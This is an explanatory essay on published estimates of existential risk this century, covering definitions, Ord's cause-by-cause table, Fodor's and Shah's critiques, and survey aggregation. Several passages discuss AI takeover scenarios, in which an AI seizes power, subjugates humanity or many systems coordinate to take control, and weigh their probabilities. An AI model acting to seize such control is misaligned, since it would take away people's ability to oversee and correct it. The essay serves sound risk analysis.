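# How large existential risk is now: the estimates, the methods behind them, and the effect of framing

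## What an estimate of existential risk states

Researchers' published estimates of the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, range from about 1% to about 50%. Near the bottom of the range, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) in a 2022 tournament gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. At the top, the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilisation even odds of getting through the century, according to Vice's *Armageddon, Explained*.

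That gap partly reflects real disagreement about the future, but people were also answering different questions. The superforecasters' 1% was for extinction, while Rees was talking about civilisation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's one in six is for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction but also futures in which people survive. Comparing such figures requires knowing which outcomes each one covers.

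### Four kinds of disaster

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has permanently collapsed, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that extinction alone would be a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. Even then, if *Homo sapiens* evolved into a successor with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling, the species would be gone, but this need not be terrible. A permanent worldwide tyranny could also destroy almost as much value as extinction without anyone dying early. Greaves therefore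 favours defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She admits that "large" is arbitrary, and that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable thresholds. Two people who expect exactly the same events can thus report different risks, because they disagree about which events are bad enough to count.

The threshold for extinction also varies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require that every living human has disappeared. The organisers of the 2022 tournament set the threshold at a world population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. If only 3,000 people survived, that would count as extinction in the tournament but not under the Sienickis' definition.

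A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whatever happens afterwards. The tournament defined it as the death of more than 10% of the population within five years. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anything in recorded history clearly qualifies, because by its figures the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades. In the Future of Life Institute interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives a lower figure for the Black Death, perhaps one in ten people worldwide, and points out that Europe lost about a third of its people without its civilisation collapsing.

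Collapse of civilisation is the loosest of the four terms. Roughly, it means the breakdown of the institutions and technology that a complex society depends on. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible.

An invented forecaster, Mara, illustrates how much an estimate depends on which event is being estimated. She divides the possible histories up to 2100 into six mutually exclusive groups and gives each a probability. In any history that involves mass death, the deaths occur within a five-year period.

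| What happens by 2100 | Mara's belief | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Collapse of civilisation | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone dies and the species cannot recover | 2% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Civilisation collapses worldwide for good, with many dead and some survivors | 1% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A permanent worldwide tyranny takes hold without mass death | 3% | no | yes | no | no |
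| Civilisation collapses worldwide, with many dead, and later recovers | 4% | no | no | yes | yes |
| A disaster kills more than a tenth of humanity and civilisation holds | 10% | no | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 80% | no | no | no | no |
| **Mara's estimate** | 100% | **2%** | **6%** | **7%** | **17%** |

Mara's 2% and 17% reflect the same beliefs applied to different categories of outcome. The tyranny is existential without being a global catastrophe, so the probability of a global catastrophe is not necessarily an upper limit on existential risk. Real forecasters' estimates also vary with the category. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave 20% for a global catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

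### Five things the estimator has to fix

An estimator of existential risk has to specify the event, the period, which causes are included, how people are assumed to respond, and whether the number is one person's belief or a summary of many people's. Writers regularly leave out each of these details.

The event is the part of an estimate that writers most often omit. Stern (2023) correctly reports Ord's figure as one for existential catastrophe, but the article's title, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, refers to extinction. The error can matter more when estimates are compared. In a passage that the wiki page *Toby Ord* reproduces, Astral Codex Ten treated Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100 and found it 16 times the tournament's median for superforecasters and 2.5 times its median for experts. Some of that difference must come from the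 collapses and dystopias that Ord counted and the tournament's extinction question left out. Nobody can say how much without knowing how Ord would divide his one in six between extinction and those other outcomes.

Estimates also cover different periods. In 2008, "this century" meant the next 92 years, while Ord's hundred years run to about 2120, which is a small difference. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers periods that differ much more. The study brought together people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and people who were worried about it. The two groups were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but their medians were closer, at 30% and 40%, for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years. Because the event and the period both changed, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

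An estimate also depends on which causes it includes. Ord's table of separate dangers puts the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at one in ten, but Michael Aird could not tell what that row covered. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) lists five possibilities, including a system that seizes power, one that tries to obey but makes a mistake, and one that faithfully serves a malicious owner. If Ord left out any that he does not consider negligible, he believes the risk is higher than the figure he gave. The table also puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 1 in 30. A researcher who adds up only the dangers that already have names will get a lower total, even if they think the overall risk is just as high.

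Conditional estimates cause a related confusion. The database of estimates at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge includes, for example, the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential if it happened. If someone puts that chance at 5% and the chance of the war at 10%, the war contributes 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. A reader who overlooks the condition would think it contributes 5.

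The human response that an estimate assumes is easy to overlook because it is rarely stated. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and generally read them as business-as-usual estimates, which assume that people keep working against a danger about as hard as they do now. They suspect that this assumption overstates the risk, though they add that economic development can make global systems more fragile, which has the opposite effect. Ord instead allowed for the efforts he expects people to make, and wrote that his figures would have been substantially higher on business as usual. Two people who agree completely might therefore give different estimates, such as one in three on business as usual and one in six after allowing for the efforts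 they expect.

Finally, an estimate can be one person's or a group's. Ord's is his own credence, the standard word for a degree of belief stated as a probability. The tournament's 1% is a median, which reveals little about how far the other answers are from it. If three people answer 1%, 1% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is 14%, which none of them believes.

### A probability for something that can happen once

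People usually check a probability by counting. If a forecaster has announced a one-in-six chance of rain on many days, it should have rained on about a sixth of them. Stern, a data scientist, calls this calibration. Frequentists, who define probability by how often an outcome occurs over many trials, can estimate a few components of existential risk. Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at around 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for asteroids is 1 in a million, so estimates can differ widely even where there are past events to count. There is no such record for total existential risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute observes in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events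 cannot supply their probability.

An estimator can instead offer a credence. Someone who gives existential catastrophe a credence of one in six considers it as likely as a fair die landing on a chosen face, and plans accordingly. A credence is reasonable only if it fits the person's other beliefs and is updated on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. Mara, for example, could not consistently put extinction at 2% and existential catastrophe at 1%, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. In most sciences, there is enough evidence that the starting belief, or prior, soon stops mattering. Evidence about existential risk is so sparse that, as Beard and colleagues note, the prior has a disproportionate influence on the estimate. This partly explains how careful people can read the same literature and reach very different estimates.

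Greaves distinguishes three things that "probability" might mean. One is the credence a person actually holds. Evidential probability is roughly the credence that the person's evidence would justify. Objective chance is a feature of the world, whether or not anyone knows it; her example is John F. Kennedy's remark that all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis had a chance between one in three and even. Most published estimates of total existential risk are credences that the estimators hope are close to the evidential probability.

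A published estimate can fall either because the world has become safer or because new evidence shows that the danger was always smaller than people thought. In a later text, Ord discusses both reasons for lowering the estimate of risk from climate change. Humanity has cut its emissions below what business as usual would have produced, which reduced the risk itself. Researchers have also found evidence that temperature will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, which changed only the estimate.

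Nobody will ever score these forecasts properly. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to do it. People could survive under a permanent tyranny, but Greaves describes a case in which they keep hoping for its fall and never learn that it is permanent. Reaching 2100 unharmed would favour someone who put the risk at 1% over someone who put it at 50% by only about two to one, since they gave survival chances of 99% and 50%. Against someone who said one in six, the advantage would be about 1.2 to one. A commenter on Aird's post proposes testing forecasters on other questions and hoping that their calibration carries over. It is unknown whether calibration on questions about next year carries over to questions about the end of civilisation.

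Stern suggests treating Ord's figures as a ranking of dangers, since nobody can verify their sizes. That seems to discard too much information. Dividing every number in Ord's table by a hundred would keep the ranking but lower the total to roughly 1 in 600, which would change the case for spending heavily on prevention.

### For and against explicit numbers

The usual alternative to a number is a phrase, but phrases can be ambiguous. The physicist Frank Tipler once said that he now thought humans would be "wiped out this century". *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) includes the remark but leaves the estimate blank. Tipler might have meant that the chance was above 50%, or only that the possibility deserves more attention. It was also unclear whether he meant extinction or the end of civilisation as we know it. Numbers make disagreements easier to see. Because Ord gave numbers,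 Aird could object to a comparison that surprised him. Ord puts the risk from environmental damage other than climate change at about 1 in 1,000, the same as nuclear war and ten times the risk from natural pandemics.

Beard and colleagues argue that dividing effort among dangers, or judging a technology that lowers one risk while raising another, requires some quantities to compare. How good these quantities must be depends on their use. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) observe that a cost-benefit calculation requires an accurate probability, while choosing which danger to tackle first may require only a ranking. Groups that want to work together sometimes need only an upper or lower bound they all agree on.

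One objection to numerical estimates is that they can give a false impression of precision. Rowe and Beard warn that numbers easily lead to overconfidence and that a bad estimate can lead to worse decisions than no estimate. Ord cautions that each figure in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, but headlines report his total of one in six without that caveat. A threefold error in either direction would put the total anywhere from about 6% to 50%, which covers most of the range of published estimates. Aird thought even this margin was too confident and would allow for errors of orders of magnitude.

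The natural way to show the uncertainty in an estimate is to publish a range. Rowe and Beard cite a study that estimated, with 90% confidence, that the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia was between 0.001% and 7%. Policymakers and journalists tend to reduce such a range to its middle or one of its ends, or to decide that experts who know so little can be ignored. Rowe and Beard argue, reasonably, that the danger deserves more attention if 7% a year cannot be ruled out.

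Anchoring, the tendency to estimate close to a number one has already seen, is harder to correct. Aird admits that just learning Ord's views shifted his own quite significantly. Before Ord's book, the available figures came largely from an informal 2008 survey, apparently with 13 participants, and Aird believes those figures contributed to his own change of career. When estimators start from earlier answers, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. To reduce anchoring, Aird offered a blank spreadsheet so that people could write down their own estimates first. He then collected as many published figures as he could find, so that no single one would dominate.

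These objections are stronger against a number given alone than against using numbers at all. Critics can correct an estimate that states the event, the period and an honest range, but a phrase like "a serious risk" is too vague to correct.

Estimates of total risk come from three kinds of method. In the simplest, one researcher weighs the evidence and states a credence. In aggregated judgement, the organisers of a survey or tournament combine many people's credences, often by taking the median. In calculation, researchers derive a probability from the record of past events or from a model of the steps that lead to catastrophe. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, judged that no estimate of human extinction risk then available rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. In 2020, Beard and colleagues found no single best method and complained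 that researchers still often cited poorly made estimates when sounder ones existed.

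## Totals given by individual researchers

Aird (2020) compiled a public spreadsheet of estimates and last updated it on 20 May 2020. It includes totals from Ord and Rees, from the philosophers John Leslie, Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, and from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement. Willard Wells and Fergus Simpson gave a risk per year.

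| Author | Year | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 1996 | Extinction | Next five centuries | 30% or more |
| Bostrom | 2002 | "Existential disaster" | None given | 25% or more |
| Rees | 2003 | End of our present civilisation | To 2100 | 50% or more |
| Wells | 2009 | Extinction | One year | 0.3–0.4% |
| Simpson | 2016 | "Global catastrophic risk" | One year | 0.2% |
| Todd | 2017 | Extinction | Next century | 3% or more |
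| MacAskill | 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 21st century | 1% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | 1 in 6 |

Aird notes that he had not properly read the works by Leslie, Bostrom, Rees, Wells and Simpson. All five also appear in the appendix to the review by Beard and colleagues, and secondhand summaries can be inaccurate. For example, Simpson wrote about "global catastrophic risk", but the appendix seems to give his 0.2% as a chance of extinction.

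### Where the totals really conflict

Leslie, Bostrom, Rees and Todd gave lower limits, so a higher estimate doesn't contradict theirs. For example, Todd's "3% or more" is compatible with Ord's one in six.

Leslie wrote that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent". Spread evenly, the remaining 30% comes to about 7% per century. Ord's estimate for all existential catastrophes would imply a similar extinction risk if he expected about four in ten of them to be extinctions.

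Someone could also accept both Rees's figure and Ord's, since a collapse of civilisation followed by recovery would count only towards Rees's. Bostrom's figure is harder to compare with the others because it has no time period.

MacAskill and Ord do disagree. They were estimating the same event over nearly the same period, and Aird converts MacAskill's 1% for the rest of this century to only 1.25% for a full hundred years. Ord's figure is about 13 times as high, and neither man has stated a difference in definitions that would account for the gap. They had probably heard each other's arguments, too. Ord recruited MacAskill and the two went on to launch effective altruism, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

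Because of such connections, Aird warns at the top of his spreadsheet that the entries are unlikely to be very independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures or talked at length. Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since it was founded, and 80,000 Hours published Todd's figure. Ord also worked at the Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey. One entry on artificial intelligence (AI) shows how a person's estimate can depend on other people's views. The researcher Rohin Shah gave about a 5% chance that AI working against humans would cause an existential catastrophe, and explained that this was his opinion before he had adjusted it for what others believed.

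The spreadsheet also contains an average of eight totals, which Aird converted to a common period of a century. Six are from the table above, one is from the 2008 survey, and one is a forecast from the website Metaculus. Their mean is 18.2% and their median 17.6%. These figures are close to Ord's estimate but give it only weak support, because his estimate is one of the eight and the others cover several different events. Leaving out only Rees's estimate lowers the mean to about 13.5%.

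Some people never published a total, but their other estimates imply a minimum. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI alone, so his total must be at least 50%. Not all researchers hold such numbers firmly. Paul Christiano, who estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, said of his figures, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

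### Ord's one in six, row by row

Ord published a breakdown of his total by cause. The table below gives his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause over the next hundred years, also expressed as a percentage.

| Cause | Ord's figure | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
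| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Plain sum of the rows** | | **19.0%** |
| **Rows combined as independent risks** | | **17.8%** |
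| **Ord's stated total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

The asteroid figure has the most data behind it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers think they have found all four of the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. The chance of one hitting Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million, and the tracked orbits lower the chance for the next century to at most a hundredth of that. Comets of that size hit about as often and are harder to detect. Smaller impacts are much more common. *The case for reducing existential risks*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. Ord's figure is 200 times lower because it counts only impacts that would destroy humanity's potential. He still had to guess whether people could deflect the object or survive the aftermath on stockpiled food.

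Ord's estimates of the natural risks are all small because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of them. He thinks this argument applies less neatly to natural pandemics, because people now travel more but also have antibiotics and understand how diseases spread. He still put them in the same range.

Ord had expected to show fairly easily that climate change could hardly be an existential risk, but found this harder than expected. A paper in *Nature* ruled out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate, at any level of carbon dioxide. Some models still allow a "moist greenhouse" with perhaps 40°C of warming, although Ord considers that unlikely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he said his figure for nuclear war was low partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from an all-out war with the existing arsenals to human extinction.

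Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. The main reason he gave Wiblin and colleagues is that a weapons programme or a cult might be trying to kill as many people as possible. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host helps them only to the extent that it helps them spread. Ord attributed little of the risk to research in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it, because the resulting pathogens stay fairly close to wild strains. In his 2024 talk, though, he named the same research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had most concerned him when he wrote the book, so it is unclear how he would divide the 1 in 30.

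Ord gets his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He puts the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity then loses control of its future at 20%.

The two remaining large rows have the least evidence to support them. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the row for "other" human-made dangers covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The row for unforeseen dangers can't rest on direct evidence. Together the two rows account for 5.3 percentage points, more than a quarter of the sum.

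Ord also dates a catastrophe from the moment humanity loses its potential, which can be long before anyone dies. If the climate passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation collapsed for good in 2300, he would count the catastrophe within his hundred years, but a survey question about deaths by 2100 would not cover it.

### Adding the rows

The rows add up to 19.0%. Treating them as independent means multiplying the chances of escaping each danger and subtracting the result from one:

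1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × …) ≈ 17.8%

Whether to add or multiply depends on what each row measures. If the 10% for AI is the chance that a catastrophe happens and AI causes it, the rows exclude one another, because humanity can lose its potential only once, and adding is correct. If it is the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in a world without the other dangers, the rows can overlap, and multiplying is correct as long as they are independent. They may well not be independent, since a world that handles AI badly might handle biotechnology badly too. That would concentrate the catastrophes in fewer possible futures and lower the total further. Either this correlation or rounding could explain why Ord's 16.7% is lower than both results.

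AI accounts for 53% of the sum of the table's rows. AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers together account for 88%, and those three rows add up to exactly one in six. Adding the "other" human-made dangers brings the share to 98%. Everything else in the table, including nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard, adds about a third of a percentage point to the total risk.

This makes the total very sensitive to the AI row. Ord says his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reconciled this with his threefold margin of error. The halfway point between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.2 from each, so a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by about that much. On this reading, "1 in 10" could mean anything from about 3% to 32%. Varying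 only the AI row across that range moves the plain sum from 12% to 41%.

A small row can also understate how much a danger matters, since one disaster can make another more likely. Wiblin and colleagues report Ord's estimate that war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk over the century, though his row for nuclear war is 0.1 percentage points. Ord also guessed that removing climate change as a source of tension and a drain on effort would lower the total by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Each row covers only the catastrophes assigned to that cause, so it is a poor guide to how much completely solving that problem would lower the total.

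### Fodor's critique

James Fodor published a long reply to Ord in 2020, arguing that Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics are far too high. He accepts that a smaller risk could still deserve attention, but disputes Ord's claim that humanity is passing through a brief period of danger, the "precipice" of the book's title. Ord reasons that this period cannot last because humanity would not survive many centuries at such odds, so his claim requires a high risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that at 1% per century such a period could perhaps go on for a very long time.

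Fodor also objects that Ord does not show how he reached his numbers. Ord more or less concedes this. He said in the interview that he meant the few pages on each risk only to tell readers what he thought, not to force them to accept his figure. Fodor instead split each catastrophe into steps, gave each step a verbal label, turned the labels into probabilities and multiplied them. He used 1% for "very unlikely", 10% for "unlikely" and 20% for something slightly less unlikely.

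For extinction by an engineered pandemic, his steps were:

1. A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible: 1%.
2. Making it becomes technically feasible within a century: 10%.
3. Some person or organisation produces and releases it: 20%.
4. Public health measures fail in all major nations: 10%.
5. Treatments and vaccines arrive too late: 10%.

The product is 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is nearly 17,000 times as high. Fodor was estimating the risk of extinction alone. That could explain the whole gap only if Ord believed that almost none of the pandemic catastrophes in his estimate would end in extinction.

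Fodor's lowest figure is for the first step. He takes about 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, directly or indirectly. The deadliest disease he knows of that spreads easily between people kills about 90%. Will Bradshaw, replying in the comments, agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard at present. But he found 1% "oddly strong", because the limits that evolution places on pathogens are not physical limits, and he expects biologists to get drastically better at searching among the possibilities over the next hundred years. He thought Fodor's weakest argument was that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, since the Soviet Union and other states spent heavily on biological weapons that they meant to spread widely among civilians, whether or not this made strategic sense.

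Bradshaw gave no total of his own. He also pointed out that specialists often withhold their reasons for fear of helping an attacker, which is a problem for any public argument about this row. A reader can't tell how much of the case for a high figure is unpublished, or whether the unpublished part is sound.

Other published estimates are closer to Fodor's. Aird lists a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who put the chance that synthetic biology ends human life or causes an unrecoverable collapse within a century at 0.0001%. They define the event much as Ord does, so definitions explain little of the gap between their estimate and his. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at 0.00019%. That is about 0.02% over a century, or roughly 1/175 of Ord's estimate. The blog series *Exaggerating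 the risks* argues that Ord gives too little support for either of his pandemic figures. It also finds little credible support for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, so the lower numbers are not obviously better founded.

Fodor estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of four steps. He gave a 50% chance that within a century someone develops AI able to outperform humans at essentially everything, then 10% each for the AI gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and either causing extinction or keeping control permanently. The product is 0.05%, compared with Ord's estimate of 10%.

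Ord and Fodor both gave a 50% chance that the technology arrives. They disagree only about what happens next, where Ord's figure is 20% and Fodor's is 0.1%. Shah replied with two estimates, one for a single dominant system, as in Fodor's steps, and one for many systems acting together.

| | Ord | Fodor | Shah, single system | Shah, many systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI arrives within a century | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
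| Existential catastrophe, if it arrives | 20% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Overall | 10% | 0.05% | 1.2% | 7.9% |

Fodor argued that intelligence alone is not enough to gain power. Hitler and Stalin took over existing institutions by winning loyalty and inspiring fear, which he thought a machine without a body would struggle to do. Shah answered that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as everyone was doing during the Covid pandemic, and that future systems might have more than humans of whatever ability lets someone dominate the world. He still put the chance of a single system gaining that much power at only 5%, half of Fodor's figure, because he expected many AI systems to exist side by side.

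Fodor also doubted that an AI would have a reason to take over. He thought Ord had assumed a machine that always maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough. Shah accepted this as a criticism of Ord's argument but considered other arguments for the same conclusion stronger. Shah put the probability of this step at 30%, because a system that had gained such power would probably have taken people by surprise, which would make them less likely to have solved the problem of its goals. This shows a weakness in long chains of probabilities. Each figure has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and if several safeguards have already failed, the next is more likely to fail too. Fodor says that his probabilities are conditional in this way, but he gave the same 10% to three different steps in a row.

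Fodor and Shah differ most on permanence. Fodor thought an AI's goals might change, as human values have, so its rule might not last. Shah saw no reason to expect a system hostile enough to subjugate humanity to change in humanity's favour, and gave 99% where Fodor gave 10%. That difference alone raises the result nearly tenfold. The 10% seems the weakest of Fodor's figures, since humans would also have to survive until the AI's goals changed.

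Shah's estimate rises from 1.2% to 7.9% when he considers that many systems with a motive to take power could do so by coordinating. Fodor's steps leave out that route. A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to disaster, so any route its author overlooks is treated as having zero probability.

Some of Fodor's evidence is now out of date. In 2020 he wrote that AI methods worked mainly where there was a clear score, as in Atari games. Shah bet that this would change within five years, and in March 2023 he added a note that ChatGPT had settled the matter. But this mostly affects the probability that the technology arrives. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of a later book by MacAskill, also gives an 80% chance that capable, planning AI systems will be feasible by 2100. Raising Fodor's 50% to 100% would only double his result, to 0.1%.

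Aird quotes Fodor as saying that nobody should take his estimates very seriously, as he gave them largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord. If Fodor's two figures replace the corresponding ones in Ord's table, the total is 5.7%, or about 1 in 18. Nearly all of that comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which Fodor did not change. A critic who wants a total below 1% has to argue against those rows too, and it is hard to know how to do that for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

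### Whether ranking inflates the largest risks

A blog post from June 2026, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, raises a different objection. When people rank uncertain estimates, the ones at the top tend to be too high, an effect statisticians call the optimiser's curse. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. If a researcher estimates A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, A ranks first because of the error.

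The post describes a simulation in which a researcher ranks 100 threats. Most of the true probabilities are tiny, and each estimate is off by a random factor, falling within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The top-ranked threat typically appears to have a probability of about 1 in 100 when the truth is nearer 1 in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of 60,000.

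Most of that comes from the assumed size of the errors. The highest of 100 random draws is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of two powers of ten, that draw is already about 100,000 times too high. With Ord's own threefold margin as the standard deviation, it would be only about 15 times too high. The author based the larger error on how widely experts' answers differ in surveys, and the gaps between Ord and Fodor suggest that errors of that size are possible. But the simulated researcher also takes every estimate at face value. Someone who starts out sceptical of all large risks, and lowers each estimate accordingly, has already corrected for at least part of the bias. It is unclear how far Ord did this.

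The author describes the model as unrigorous and says the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. Dividing Ord's 10% for AI by 50,000 would give 1 in 500,000, far below even Fodor's 1 in 2,000. The direction of the bias is more convincing than its estimated size. Ord's largest estimates also have the least evidence behind them, so the curse would distort them most.

### Revisions since 2020

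In his 2024 talk, Ord reviewed four of the risks he had assessed. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because of lower emissions and new evidence on how strongly temperature responds to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn.

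He found no clear rise or fall in the risk from pandemics. Covid had exposed weak institutions, and language models might help attackers, but scientists had produced several vaccines within a year. The changes in AI were also mixed. He thought it helped that leading systems had learned a great deal about human values from text and were not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

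He gave no new numbers. He explained that he had rounded most of his original figures to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed by that much. The two risks that had clearly risen or fallen could hardly have changed his total anyway. If the nuclear risk had doubled and the climate risk had vanished, the rows would still add up to 19.0%.

In a later interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, the host reminded Ord that his book had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. Ord replied that it was "certainly less speculative now". He was describing the evidence, which can improve without making the danger more probable than he already thought. In another later interview, The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, his total was still roughly one in six. His figures are so coarse that the risk from AI could have doubled or halved since 2020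 without changing its row in his table.

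## Totals from surveys and forecasting tournaments

Ord's one in six is a single philosopher's judgement, and Fodor could only answer it with judgements of his own. The organisers of a survey or tournament ask many people instead, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. That works only if some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low, so the choice of respondents matters a great deal. Specialists know most about a danger, but many of them may have entered the field because they were already worried about it. What the organisers tell respondents can also affect the answers, since a list of earlier estimates can act as an anchor. If respondents debate, they may pass on good arguments or just drift towards agreement.

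### How many answers become one number

Suppose nine people estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as follows:

0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 30%, 60%

The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 11.1%, which is higher than seven of the nine answers. Nearly all of it comes from the two highest answers. Without them, the mean would fall to 1.4% and the median would still be 1%.

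Some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which here means multiplying the nine answers together and taking the ninth root. It comes to 1.3%. High answers affect it less than they affect the mean, but very low answers affect it more, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. If the most optimistic person had answered 0.00001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.6%, while the mean and median would hardly have changed.

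Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why people disagree. Someone who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-nine chance that the true figure is 60% adds almost seven percentage points. If the extreme answers come from carelessness, the median is safer, since it ignores how extreme they are. Organisers usually report the median, which for existential risk tends to be lower than the mean, because an answer can be 50 points above 1% but never more than one point below it.

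The difference between the mean and the median can be even larger with real forecasters. As of January 2025, 44 people had answered Metaculus' question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. If that mean is a plain average, the more worried half must have averaged at least 37%.

### The 2008 Oxford survey

In an informal questionnaire at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the medians.

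| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
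| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| **Any cause** | – | – | **19%** |

The extinction figures for separate causes add up to 16.6%, excluding nuclear war, which is already counted under all wars. Medians don't have to add up, so the 2.4-point gap between this sum and the overall estimate doesn't necessarily represent the risk respondents assigned to other dangers. Respondents could add their own dangers to the form, though, and several named a totalitarian world government, climate-related disasters, resource shortages, or threats that nobody could specify.

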